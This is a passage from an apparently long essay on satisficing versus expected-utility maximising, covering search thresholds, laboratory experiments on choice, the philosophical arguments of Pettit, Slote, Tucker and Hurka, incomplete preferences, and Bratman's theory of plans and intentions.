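| Lowest price she accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average cost of search | Average left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £170,000 | 3.3 | £185,000 | £6,700 | £178,300 |
| £180,000 | 5 | £190,000 | £10,000 | £180,000 |
| £190,000 | 10 | £195,000 | £20,000 | £175,000 |

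Dean derives the general rule, in which k is the cost of looking at one more option, f describes how likely each level of utility is, and u\* is the threshold:

k = ∫ (u − u\*) f(u) du, taken over all u above u\*

He also works backwards from the end of the search to show why the threshold stays the same throughout. When one option is left, it is worth a look only if the best so far is below u\*. When two are left and the best so far is below u\*, the searcher should look at one at least, since she can always stop after it. If the best so far is above u\*, she knows she would stop after the next look whatever it turned up, so she can judge that look by itself, and it isn't worth taking. The same reasoning applies to any number of remaining options.

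So a maximiser in these conditions, like Simon's satisficer, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches a fixed level. But this depends on Dean's searcher being able to return to earlier options and knowing from the start how good the options tend to be. If a house seller can't return to offers she has refused, and only two more buyers will ever come, she should accept no less than about £159,500 now and £148,000 from the next buyer. And if she doesn't know what houses like hers fetch, low bids are evidence that her threshold is too high, so a maximiser would lower it much as Simon's satisficer does.

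Expected-utility theory can accommodate satisficing in this way without becoming empty, because it still constrains the seller's threshold. The threshold must fall when searching becomes more expensive. If every possible offer rises by £10,000, the threshold must rise by £10,000. If the offers spread out around the same average, from £50,000 to £250,000, the threshold must rise to about £221,700, because the seller can reject the lower offers and profit from the higher ones. The number of options shouldn't affect the threshold. A seller who wants only money and holds out for £180,000 whether each offer costs her £2,000 or £8,000 to obtain isn't maximising expected utility.

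### Choices that cannot tell the two apart

Satisficing can also be represented as maximising without mentioning costs. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe an employer who interviews applicants in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last if none is. They prove that, whichever applicants turn up, her choices match those of someone who picks the best applicant on a single fixed ranking.

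We construct the ranking by putting the satisfactory applicants at the top, in the order in which she would interview them, and the unsatisfactory ones below, in the reverse of that order. If any satisfactory applicants turn up, the highest-ranked of those who turn up is the first satisfactory one she will meet. If none do, the highest-ranked is the last person she will meet. In both cases she hires the highest-ranked applicant.

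Suppose the employer would value Alice at −1, Ben at −2, Cara at 1 and Dan at 3, and would accept anyone she values at 0 or above. The ranking is then Cara, Dan, Ben, Alice. It predicts her hiring perfectly, but it places Cara above Dan and Ben above Alice, although she would value Dan more than Cara and Alice more than Ben.

On the constructivist reading of utility, this may be all a defender needs. We can assign the applicants utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, and the employer then counts as maximising. A realist should be less convinced. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man who always takes the top file from an alphabetical pile and ignores what is in it. His choices look like a preference for one candidate over another, but he only likes taking the top file. They also imagine someone whose habits systematically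 make him as unhappy as possible, so that his choices fit the exact opposite of the ranking he would endorse.

The result doesn't make maximising trivial. Osborne and Rubinstein count 24 possible ways of choosing from three options and the pairs among them, and only six fit any ranking. Satisficing in a fixed order fits a ranking, but it may not if the order changes with the length of the list. Suppose the employer goes through short lists alphabetically and long lists by date of application, and that Dan applied first. She hires Dan when all four apply and Cara when only Cara and Dan do, which breaks property α.

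Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that if the search order changes from one occasion to the next and nobody records it, any pattern of final choices is consistent with satisficing. We need only assume that every option was good enough and that the person took whichever she came across first. An economist who says that a shopper made a puzzling purchase because she was satisficing, without knowing how she went round the shop, has explained as little as the table that made Herb a maximiser.

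An observer who can see the order of the list can tell the two theories apart. A maximiser who is never indifferent between two applicants hires the same person whichever end of the list she starts from. The satisficing employer hires Cara when she starts with Alice, and Dan when she starts at the other end. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, show that the satisficer's choices fit a ranking with just two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, in which she breaks ties in favour of the first satisfactory applicant, or the last applicant if none is satisfactory. A defender could therefore call her a maximiser who is indifferent between Cara and Dan. But he would then have to say that she would not mind which of them she got if she had interviewed both, and we can test that by asking her.

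Records of the search itself allow further tests. In another set of slides, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (2017), Dean notes that a satisficer's choice should be the last option she looked at, unless she looked at everything, and that the value of the best option she has seen so far should predict whether she keeps searching.

### Watching students search

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, found a way to follow a search in the laboratory. They gave students at New York University lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, written out in words as sums like "four plus eight minus four". Each sum had either three or seven additions and subtractions. The experimenters knew which amount was largest, but the students had to do arithmetic to find it.

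In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit and were paid the value of their choices in two randomly picked rounds. They failed to choose the largest sum almost 38% of the time. The failure rate was 7% with ten easy sums and 65% with forty hard ones, where the average loss was $7.12.

Another 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes, and the one that counted was whatever they had selected at a random moment, which they learned only afterwards. It therefore paid them to keep the best sum they had found so far selected. For 68 of the 76, the selections moved upwards in value consistently enough to suggest that they were working out one sum at a time and keeping the better one. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these students stopped looking:

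| Sums on the list | Easy sums | Hard sums |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly sorted about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue with easy sums and 78% with hard ones, compared with 50% by chance. They describe the group better than they describe individual students, since the estimates assume that everyone facing the same kind of list had the same threshold, and a few students fitted badly. The main rival explanation, that students read every sum but made mistakes in their arithmetic, did worse. Under the fitted model, such students would have missed the best of forty hard sums 44% of the time, but the actual students missed it 81% of the time.

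The results only partly support the defender. The thresholds are lower for hard sums, as they should be if hard sums take more effort. But they also rise with the length of the list, which an optimal threshold would not do.

The values of the sums averaged about $4, and higher values were increasingly rare, so a student holding a sum worth x dollars could expect to gain about 4·e^(−x/4) dollars from working out one more. In the version without a time limit, students facing easy sums stopped at about $10.05 on lists of 10 and $16.38 on lists of 40. If they cared about money and effort and both thresholds were optimal, working out one more sum must have cost them about 32 cents on the short list and less than 7 cents on the long one, even though the sums were equally hard on both. A defender of expected-utility maximisation can always posit a cost that shrinks as the list grows, but the only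 evidence for it in the experiment is the thresholds it is meant to explain.

The random clock made later selections less and less likely to count, so a maximiser's threshold should have fallen as the round went on. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that it did. They suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many settings, as Simon proposed. Outside the laboratory, people often don't know how good the options are, and examining more of them when more are available is a sensible way to find out. The students may have brought that habit to the experiment. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues also found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

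### Local and global optimising

A satisficer and an optimiser can end a search at the same point for different reasons. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) gives the example of a diner moving along a cafeteria counter. If she takes the first meal that is nourishing and tasty enough, she has to know what she counts as enough. If she stops because looking further isn't worth it, she has to know how likely a better meal is, how much better it might be and how much time and effort it would take to keep looking. Schmidtz concludes that neither rule reduces to the other. He objects that if we reinterpret all satisficing as a subtle kind of optimising, we credit people with calculations they often don't make, and often couldn't make with the information they have.

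Defenders' standard reply is that people need only behave as if they maximised, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces to Milton Friedman. This answers Schmidtz only if the theory's sole purpose is to predict behaviour, and then it has to predict well, which the students' thresholds show it doesn't always do. A defender who also wants to explain why the diner's choice was reasonable needs to connect the theory to something about her.

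Schmidtz argues that satisficing in one part of life can serve optimising over the whole. A person seeks a local optimum when she tries to make one part of her life, such as her housing or her wardrobe, go as well as possible, and a global optimum when she tries to make her life as a whole go as well as possible. Since time spent on one part is lost to the others, a global optimiser will keep most of her searches short. She can limit her effort, for instance by taking the best house she sees in a month, or she can satisfice by stopping at the first house that is good enough. A commuter who is late for her train and grabs any clean blouse hasn't made the best choice from her wardrobe, and her choice makes sense only when we take the train into account.

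Schmidtz thinks satisficing suits people who know exactly what they want, and searches in which the best option is only slightly better than a good enough one. He thinks people who know their options better than their requirements should look for the best within a limit. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first that had 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, and he bought it and stayed.

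For Schmidtz, satisficing has only instrumental value. When we satisfice, we give up the chance of something better, and we need a reason for doing so that comes from our wider aims. His objection counts against maximising as an account of how people think, but not as the aim that makes their shortcuts reasonable.

Pettit's thesis A, from his 1984 exchange with Slote, separates the aim from the thinking even further. On this view, ease of calculation and moderation may be by-products of satisficing that a person would destroy by maximising directly. Suppose a seller wants an untroubled sale, but at every offer she works out whether the peace of mind from accepting outweighs the money she might gain by waiting. She is then doing the calculations she wanted to avoid. A man who is content with enough only as long as contentment benefits him has a similar problem, because he has to keep checking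 whether it still does.

Under Thesis A, the reason to satisfice is the good that satisficing brings, which is a maximising reason for not maximising. The thesis is only that ease and moderation *may* depend on not calculating, and this will vary between people, since some sellers can do the calculation once, fix a price and stop thinking about it.

### The cost of deciding how to decide

Deciding when to stop searching also takes time. Suppose the seller wants to maximise and takes into account the time she spends deliberating. Before looking for a buyer, she should work out the best threshold. But that calculation takes time, so she should first work out whether it is worth doing, which also takes time, and so on. She can never begin if she must first show that each step is worth taking.

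Savage worried about this in the 1960s. In a passage quoted in the *Bounded Rationality* entry, he considers a person who has to bet on a distant digit of π. His theory requires her to know everything that follows logically from what she knows, so she ought to compute the digit, even if this costs more than the prize is worth. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected it would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

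A seller who guesses £175,000 instead of calculating £180,000 loses only £500 on average, so she would be foolish to spend a week on the problem. This suggests that the higher levels hardly matter. But we know the loss is small because we did the calculation, and she may have no idea how much a bad guess would cost her.

Schmidtz prefers to stop the regress with satisficing. When a shopper compares brands of toothpaste, the best moment to stop depends on such things as the chance of finding a better brand, and this information isn't worth collecting for toothpaste. Schmidtz accepts the objection that she needs only a roughly right stopping point, but replies that she is then satisficing about when to stop. At some point she has to rely on a rule that she hasn't shown to be the best.

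Others avoid the regress by having the theorist, rather than the decision-maker, calculate which rule is best. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant models a decision-maker as a simple machine and measures a rule's complexity by the number of internal states needed to carry it out. He proves that the rules which best trade off utility against complexity are satisficing procedures whose behaviour depends on what the machine has encountered so far.

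The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths generalised this approach in 2020 under the name resource-rational analysis. They ask which procedure, among those a mind with limited time and memory could run, has the highest expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to the time and effort of running it. Evolution, practice or teaching may have given people something close to that procedure, so no one has to find it by deliberating, and the regress doesn't start.

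The theorist still has to say which procedures are available and how much time and effort each one takes. If her predictions fail, she may revise these assumptions, which is harmless if she can check the new ones separately, for example by measuring how long people take or how much they can remember. Otherwise she can fit any behaviour by adjusting the time and effort she assumes, just as she could by adjusting Herb's utilities.

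### Judging the rule by its results

Savage's gambler, the toothpaste shopper and the seller who wants some peace would all do badly if they used maximising as a procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes how theories of rationality have taken people's limits into account, either by changing the standard or by keeping it and concluding that people fall short. A defender of expected utility can take a position between these, keeping the standard but applying it to procedures as well as to single choices. On this view, the gambler does nothing wrong when she guesses the digit, because guessing is the better policy for someone who computes as slowly as she does.

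People, including satisficers, can still fail the standard when it is applied in this way. Suppose the seller decides that £199,000 is the least she will accept, and sticks to it. Only one offer in a hundred will reach that level. She follows Simon's steps perfectly, but her rule is terrible because she will spend an average of £200,000 on the search and sell for an average of £199,500.

It is less clear that the standard has to be the *best* available procedure. The seller who guessed £175,000 used a rule that was £500 worse than another available to her, and few people would call her irrational for it. The defender can explain this by saying that finding the better rule might have cost her more than £500. Slote would say that her rule was good enough. As long as better options cost something to find, both explanations fit, so examples of searching can't settle the dispute.

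## Knowingly choosing less than the best

Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, removes the search from the house-sale example. A seller who accepts $150,000 because it is good enough may be perfectly rational, even if she expects to get more by holding out. But if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, that are otherwise identical, taking the lower one would be obviously irrational, even though $150,000 is still good enough.

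Tenenbaum uses the contrast to test two satisficing rules. Under the general rule, every choice has a level that counts as good enough, and you may take any option simply because it reaches that level, even when a better one is available. This rule permits you to accept the lower offer in both sales. It also permits you to choose the worse of two ice creams that cost the same and are equally fattening. The restricted rule gives this permission only in some situations, such as when you are short of time or the options are hard to compare. It deals sensibly with the ice cream. If you have already bought the worse one and see a delivery of the better one on your way out, you needn't go back, even though the shop gives refunds without question.

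The general rule conflicts with maximising, but it is hard to believe. A maximiser can explain the more believable restricted rule by the time, effort and money it saves on searching and deciding. So the satisficer needs a case in which it seems reasonable to turn down something better, and in which nothing like these savings explains why.

### A snack and a wish

Michael Slote thought he had found such cases. In one, which Hurka retells in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, you have had a good lunch. You are neither hungry nor full, and you would enjoy a chocolate bar or a soft drink. Both are close by and free, but you don't bother. In another, the hero of a fairy tale is granted a wish and asks for a pot of gold, when he could have had far more. He doesn't have to look for anything, and a bigger wish would take no longer to say.

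Slote's view is that these people may decline the extra because they have enough without it. Pettit's thesis A allowed satisficing for the sake of its benefits, but his thesis B concerns sub-maximising, which means knowingly choosing an option that one ranks below another available option, all things considered. Pettit argues that this is irrational, from two premises:

- Someone who ranks A above B thereby has a reason to choose A over B, and none to choose B over A.
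- To rank A above B just is to be disposed to choose A, other things being equal.

If she takes B anyway, then either she has acted against the only reason she had, or she had another reason to take B and didn't really rank A higher. Byron, in *Satisficing and Maximizing*, illustrates the same puzzle with wine. You prefer Zinfandel to Shiraz and have a bottle of each. Your preference when you choose presumably reflects all your reasons, including the fact that the Shiraz is perfectly drinkable, so it is hard to see how that fact could then justify opening the Shiraz.

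Byron doesn't think this refutes Slote. The puzzle depends on the assumption that we should judge a choice by how well it brings about what the agent prefers. If rationality instead imposed duties, as many people think morality does, it might require only that we reach a certain level, and going beyond that level would be optional.

Pettit's premises are also in tension. If you have declined the free chocolate every afternoon for years, you are not disposed to choose it. The premise about dispositions then implies that you don't rank it higher, so you aren't sub-maximising and Pettit has nothing to criticise. He can call people irrational only if they are disposed to take the better option but sometimes fail to, through distraction or weakness of will. Thesis B therefore rules out these lapses, but not the settled habit of taking less that Slote was defending.

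### Does a better description always exist?

Pettit claims that we can redescribe every case like Slote's so that the person chooses what she ranks highest. Perhaps you would rather keep your appetite for dinner, or you dislike being someone who eats whenever food is free. Perhaps the hero would be ashamed to look greedy, or fears what great wealth would do to his children.

Any of these could be true, and each has consequences beyond the choice it explains. If you were saving your appetite, you should take the chocolate on a day when dinner is cancelled. If you object to unnecessary eating, you should be slightly sorry when a friend brings you a bar anyway. A hero who fears great wealth should also be reluctant to inherit it. If these predictions hold, Pettit's defence succeeds and Slote has misdescribed his example. If they fail, the defender can look for another hidden preference. But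 if the refusal is the only evidence for it, he is deriving the ranking from the choice, as we did when we assigned utility 1 to whatever Herb bought.

*We Are Optimizers* discusses an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was on holiday on the Italian Riviera when she had the chance to go to Rome. She thought she would be happier there, despite the hassle, but she was content where she was and stayed. The manuscript supposes that she had seven days left and would spend one travelling, that a day was worth 12 units in Rome and 10 on the Riviera, and that the hassle took away 2 units. Rome then comes to 6·12 − 2 = 70 and the Riviera to 7·10 = 70, so she loses nothing by staying. But Greenspan's example was about someone who would be happier in Rome *after* allowing for the hassle. If the hassle takes away only 1 unit, Rome comes to 71 and she has again chosen less than the best.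 The manuscript acknowledges that the verdict depends on a single unit, but the only reason in the story to choose 2 rather than 1 is that she stayed.

Pettit's argument is also narrower than philosophers' use of it. It is about fulfilling one's preferences, and it doesn't discuss expected utility, plans or risk. So even if he is right about the snack, he gives no reason to think that the maximising model can accommodate the student who sticks to her plan to spend the afternoon in the library or the homeowner who dreads a loss.

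### Better in what sense?

Dreier (2004), in *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, finds that examples of rational satisficing always look like something else that a maximiser could accommodate. One example is a house sale with an acceptable price fixed in advance. More fundamentally, he objects that rational satisficing may make no sense, because it lacks a notion of the good independent of what one should aim at.

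A satisficer says that A is better than B but that choosing B is still rational. On the constructivist reading of utility, "A is better" can only mean that she prefers A, because there is no separate scale on which A could rank higher without her preferring it. If "better" means more pleasant or more profitable, there is such a scale, but then the maximiser can agree with everything the satisficer says, because the maximiser never claimed that people should get as much pleasure or money as possible.

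To disagree with her, the satisficer needs a measure of how good an option is overall that doesn't settle what to choose. Realists about utility can at least look for one, since they don't build utility out of preferences. Hurka notes that satisficing can be combined with any view of what is good for a person, but finds it far more attractive for pleasure and happiness than for achievement. Once someone is content, nothing seems to require her to become ecstatic. But it would be strange if a composer like Bach, who could write good enough music with very little effort, had no reason to do better. If Hurka is right, "good enough" is not a general principle of choice, and it appeals to us because we think of examples like snacks.

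"Good enough" may also mean meeting either an absolute threshold, which is a fixed level of goodness, or a comparative threshold, which is a reasonable share of the largest improvement available. On a well-being scale from 0 to 100, for example, the absolute threshold might be 60 and the comparative one 80% of the best possible improvement.

| Level now | Best level available | Absolute threshold requires | Comparative threshold requires |
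|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| 70 | 100 | No improvement | 94 |

The absolute rule requires someone who can't reach 60 to maximise, but allows someone already past 60 to ignore a free improvement. The comparative rule does neither. Slote's writings suggest both rules. Hurka accepts the absolute rule for pleasure and happiness, which fits the snack after a good lunch. He rejects the comparative rule because it would allow you to relieve only most of a person's intense pain when you could relieve all of it without any sacrifice.

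The table also shows that satisficing has content, as long as we fix the thresholds before looking at the choice. Tenenbaum stipulates that the general rule may not define "good enough" as the best option in the set, since maximising would then be a kind of satisficing. The threshold must not be set too low either. If "good enough" can drop to the level of whatever the agent chose, nobody ever falls short, and satisficers have emptied their theory as easily as maximisers can empty theirs. *We Are Optimizers* makes this charge against Slote, who held that a choice can be reasonable given the agent's own outlook without being justifiable to everyone. A standard that approves whatever each person finds reasonable gives her no advice.

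### Reasons that justify without requiring

In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker argues that most defenders of satisficing have defended something else. Tucker's Mary wants as much well-being as she can get, but takes less because getting more would conflict with something else she cares about. Suzy wants only a certain amount, purely for its own sake, and takes an option that provides it while knowing that another would provide more. Tucker calls only Suzy a satisficer. Mary has a countervailing reason to take less, and Tucker reads Slote's moderate person the same way. The moderate person accepts that he has a standing reason to take the best, but thinks that not needing it is a reason against taking it.

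Mary chooses less than the best only if we measure her options by well-being alone. If her overall ranking also reflects her other concern, she chooses what she ranks highest, and her choice poses no problem for expected-utility theory. Suzy's choice is harder to reconcile with the theory. Suppose she chooses a life with 9,000,000 units of well-being over an otherwise identical life with 9,000,001.

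Her critics say she has insufficient reason for her choice. They hold that an option's being better is a reason to choose it, and that she may pass over that reason only if she has a countervailing one. Tucker accepts that she has a reason to take the extra unit but denies that she needs a countervailing reason to decline it. Some reasons require an action unless something outweighs them, as the prospect of great pain requires you to refuse an operation. Other reasons only justify an action, as the pleasure of a snack makes it reasonable to eat one without making it unreasonable to go without. On Tucker's proposal, the fact that an option is better requires you to take it only if the alternative is not good enough. If the alternative is good enough, that fact merely justifies taking the better option.

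This challenges Pettit's premise that ranking A above B gives a reason for A and none for B. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't follow that choosing B is irrational, unless every such reason requires the choice it supports rather than merely justifying it. Tucker complains that critics have treated it as obvious that all such reasons do require. The fullest defence Tucker could find was Shelly Kagan's remark that a reason that justified without requiring would be hard to imagine.

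Ben Bradley objects that giving up the extra unit is gratuitous, since there is no reason to do it. Tucker answers that nine million units of well-being are an excellent reason to choose an option, and therefore to reject the others. He compares this to a choice between giving Joe 50 units and giving Jack 50 units. If only the total counts, the same reason justifies either choice. The comparison helps less than Tucker suggests, because nothing favours Joe over Jack, whereas the extra unit favours one of Suzy's options over the other. To explain why she may ignore the extra unit, Tucker must rely on the claim that it only justifies choosing the larger option and does not require it.

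The remaining objection is that Suzy chooses a poor means to her own end. Tucker replies that her end is to have *at least* nine million units, and both options achieve it.

This reply gives the maximiser an opening. If all that Suzy ultimately wants is to reach a certain level, we can give every outcome at or above it a utility of 1 and every outcome below it a utility of 0. Suzy is then indifferent between her two options, and she maximises whichever she takes. But this function also tells her how to gamble. Suppose the fairy-tale hero wants £1 million and has to choose between two lotteries:

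- a 51% chance of £1 million, and otherwise nothing
- a 50% chance of £1 million, and otherwise £900,000

The function gives these lotteries expected utilities of 0.51 and 0.50, so he must risk ending up with nothing for one percentage point, which hardly anyone would do. The defender does better with a utility that rises steadily up to £1 million and then stays flat, which gives the lotteries expected utilities of 0.51 and 0.95.

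Even so, where his utility function is flat, the hero doesn't care whether he gets £1 million or £2 million. If he likes biscuits and the genie offers him one with the larger sum, he should take that offer. If he does, he is a maximiser with limited wants. But if he still asks for £1 million, and says sincerely that £2 million and a biscuit would be better all things considered, he is not indifferent, and the flat function misdescribes him.

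The defender can then call the hero irrational, look for a further preference, or concede. Conceding would mean giving up the step from preference to choice, which assumes that a rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility. The defender could still keep all the axioms, because the hero's preferences can be complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Tucker doesn't claim to have shown that we should give up the assumption, and describes the result as a stalemate, with no good argument yet on either side.

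### When neither option is better

We expect a seller to have some latitude, so that she may accept $150,000 but would be no less rational if she held out for a little more, or for a little more than that. Tenenbaum objects that the maximiser seems forced to say either that only one stopping point is right or that the seller is exactly indifferent between them all. The maximiser can reply that the best rule of thumb may not distinguish between the stopping points. Another possible reply is that the seller's preferences are incomplete, because her attitudes don't determine exactly how much money she would trade for convenience.

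Adding a small bonus to one option can show whether someone is indifferent or has incomplete preferences. Suppose the seller can have $150,000 today or $155,000 in two weeks, both guaranteed, and neither seems better to her. If she were indifferent, an extra $50 today would make her prefer today's offer. If she is still undecided, she wasn't indifferent, and her preferences violate completeness.

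A set of utility functions can represent her, though no single one can. Suppose she wouldn't wait a week for less than $1,000, would certainly wait for more than $4,000, and has no settled view in between. Each value in that range gives a different utility function, and an option is permissible unless some other option ranks higher on all of them.

| Offer | Worth today if a week costs $1,000 | Worth today if a week costs $4,000 | Permissible? |
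|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 today | $150,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| $155,000 in two weeks | $153,000 | $147,000 | Yes |
| $156,000 in four weeks | $152,000 | $140,000 | No, worse than waiting two weeks |
| $149,000 today | $149,000 | $149,000 | No, worse than $150,000 today |

This produces both parts of Tenenbaum's contrast. The seller may take $150,000 or wait, but she may no longer take $150,000 if someone offers her $160,000 today. If she takes $150,000 in the original case, she doesn't sub-maximise, because she doesn't rank it below any available option.

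So a defender of maximising can accommodate this kind of latitude by giving up completeness, which many people sympathetic to maximising doubted anyway. Her theory then rules out less, and how much less depends on how much the seller leaves unsettled. If the seller had no view at all about what a week was worth, the theory would rule out only offers that were lower and no sooner than another, or later and no higher.

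Giving up completeness causes another problem when choices come one after another. Suppose the seller turns down $150,000 today in favour of $155,000 in two weeks. An hour later the buyer offers her $149,000 today instead, and she accepts. A rule that assesses each decision separately permits both, since the later sale is worth somewhere between $147,000 and $153,000 to her. But she ends up with $149,000 when she could have had $150,000, which is better on every one of her utility functions.

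### When there is no best option

Satisficers also appeal to choices in which there is always a better option. Tucker's example is a genie who will give your life any degree of well-being you name. There is no highest degree, so you could always have named a higher one.

Your preferences here may be complete and transitive, because you always prefer more to less. Such preferences guarantee a best option among finitely many, but an endless series need not have one. The defender can keep all the axioms, but she has to give up the assumption that there is a best option to choose. If she insists that you must never take an option when a better one is available, her rule is impossible to obey, because every answer you can give the genie is wrong. That makes the rule doubtful, as we saw with an "ought" that nobody can break.

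Roy Sorensen accepts that whatever you choose will be irrational. Tucker says that many other philosophers find it obvious that you can rationally choose some arbitrarily high degree of well-being.

A limit on utility helps only a little. Suppose the genie offers years of happy life, and *n* years have a utility of 1 − 1/*n*. A hundred years have a utility of 0.99, a thousand have 0.999, and no number of years reaches 1. There is still no best wish, but after a thousand years you could never gain more than another 0.001, so it makes sense to say you are close enough. If the utility of *n* years is *n*, there is no limit to be close to. Hurka's comparative threshold can't be applied in that case, because it is a share of the largest possible improvement and there is no upper limit on the possible improvement. You could then use only an absolute level to decide when to stop.

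A defender of maximising can retreat to a weaker norm, on which you should choose the best option if there is one. But that norm doesn't rule out asking the genie for just one extra afternoon. If we think that request is foolish, we need a standard of what is enough, and maximising doesn't supply one. This strengthens the case for satisficing, though less than Slote wanted, because his satisficer turns down the best available option and the genie case has no best option.

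The philosopher John Pollock described a version that replaces the genie with time. An immortal woman owns a bottle of wine that improves every year, forever. Drinking it in year *n* is worth *n* to her, and never drinking it is worth nothing. Each year she compares opening it now with opening it next year, and waiting is better by 1. If she always acts on that comparison, she never drinks the wine, which is worse than drinking it in any year. She would do better to choose a year in advance and open the bottle then, even though waiting one more year would still be better.

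## Plans and intentions that limit later choices

Pollock's immortal woman has to pick a year to open her wine and then stop comparing it with the next. Similarly, a student who decides at breakfast to go to the library walks past the café without weighing the two again. The expected-utility formula has no term for her earlier decision.

### What intentions do

Bratman (1987) developed a theory of intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he explains that people have two reasons to settle matters in advance. They often lack time to deliberate when the moment to act arrives, and they need to coordinate their actions with other people and with their own later activities.

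Suppose Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he must decide how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without considering how comfortable it is. That leaves a cab or the bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them in the ordinary way, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

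Even a strong desire doesn't limit other choices as an intention does. Someone may want equally badly to be in San Francisco on Sunday evening and to stay with her friend, without being irrational. She also has no need to look up bus times for a trip she merely wants to take. But she is irrational if she intends both to make the trip and to stay, knowing she can't do both.

Intentions also resist reconsideration, up to a point. If Bratman learns that he can't get home on Sunday, he has to think again, because he can't rationally intend what he believes is impossible. If he learns of another reason to go home, he has nothing to reconsider. But suppose he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and on arriving finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or hears that a string quartet is playing nearby. Either discovery might prompt him to think again, but he may reasonably ignore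 it and go in.

Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable, and saw no general reason to act on it if that view turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison makes it easy to overlook the value of stability. But he doesn't treat an intention as an ordinary extra reason for the act either. If it were one, people could create reasons for doing anything just by deciding to do it. This result is known as bootstrapping, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is widely regarded as implausible. Bratman assumes that practical rationality is fundamentally about satisfying rational desires, and that plans matter because planning helps us satisfy them. His view is therefore closer to the maximiser's than the frequent use of his work as a counterexample might suggest.

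### Habit, precommitment and sunk costs

Habitual conduct can look like plan-following but raises different questions. A student who walks to the library every afternoon out of habit may never have decided to go. If the library is shut, her habit doesn't prompt her to do anything else, whereas someone who planned to spend the afternoon reading will look for another place to read.

Precommitment changes the options or what they are worth. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens. A writer might bet a friend £500 that she will finish her chapter by Friday. EU theory accommodates both easily, since Ulysses has one fewer option and the writer will lose £500 if she misses her deadline. Carrying out a plan can have the same effect by accident, as when someone buys a non-refundable plane ticket and then has a new reason to travel.

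Sunk-cost reasoning is based on what has already been spent or sacrificed, as when a man with a cold goes to a concert because he paid £30 for the ticket, although the money is gone whether he goes or not. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) discusses Thomas Kelly's suggestion that wanting one's earlier sacrifices not to have been in vain can be sensible. Even if Kelly is right, his suggestion doesn't apply to the student, because she has sacrificed nothing for her plan since breakfast.

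### Four ways to count plan-following as maximising

A defender of EU theory can begin with the cost of thinking. Suppose that reopening the question would cost the student 3 units of time and attention, and that on one afternoon in ten she would find something better than the library by 20. Her expected gain from reconsidering is

0.1·20 − 3 = −1

so she does better to walk on. On one afternoon in ten she thereby misses a net gain of 17, but she couldn't have known which afternoon it was. Reconsidering starts to pay when the chance of finding the better option rises above 15%. If a friend waves excitedly from the café and that raises the chance to one in four, the expected gain is 5 − 3 = 2, and she should stop.

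If the student had to work this out every afternoon, she would face the same regress as the house seller deciding how long to deliberate. Bratman observes that people mostly rely on habits of reconsideration, and he judges those habits by their long-run results. Suppose the student notices something unusual on 20 afternoons out of 100, including 8 of the 10 on which there is something better to do.

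| When she reconsiders | Total cost | Total gain | Net result over 100 afternoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every afternoon | 300 | 200 | −100 |
| Only when she notices something unusual | 60 | 160 | 100 |

Bratman's standard for habits is a satisficing one, because it requires only that a habit's expected benefit exceed an appropriate threshold, not that the habit be the best possible.

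This explanation has content because it predicts that people will reopen their plans more readily when thinking takes little time or effort, when a lot is at stake and when they have had relevant news. An observer can often tell how much time and effort deliberation would take without looking at whether the person stuck to her plan. If the student is just as unwilling to reconsider when she has a free hour and a job offer, the explanation fails.

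The defender can also appeal to coordination. If a classmate is meeting the student in the library at four, going to the café will spoil his afternoon as well as hers. A reputation for keeping plans also brings benefits beyond any single afternoon. Bratman points out that if I know you seldom reconsider your arrangements, I will be more willing to arrange lunch with you and will go further out of my way to be there. People also need to coordinate their own actions over time. Someone starting a book makes sacrifices that are worthwhile only if she will still be writing it next year. If this explanation is right, people should keep more firmly to plans that others rely on than to plans nobody would notice them dropping.

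More simply, we could give the student a preference for finishing what she planned. Bratman attributes a version of this idea to Jordan Howard Sobel, who suggested that a person may put a premium on steadfastness, and a related version to Wlodek Rabinowicz, who held that a plan may influence the preferences of the person who chose it. If the library is worth 10 in other respects and the premium is 2, it is now worth 12. We can test a fixed premium, because it implies that she should drop any plan for something better by more than 2 and keep it against anything better by less. But if the premium is large for today's plan and tiny for tomorrow's, and we know this only from what she does, we are again fitting utilities to choices, as we did when we assigned utility 1 to whatever Herb bought. Bratman objects for a different reason: a bare wish for one's attitudes to match from one hour to the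 next seems to him mere mental tidiness.

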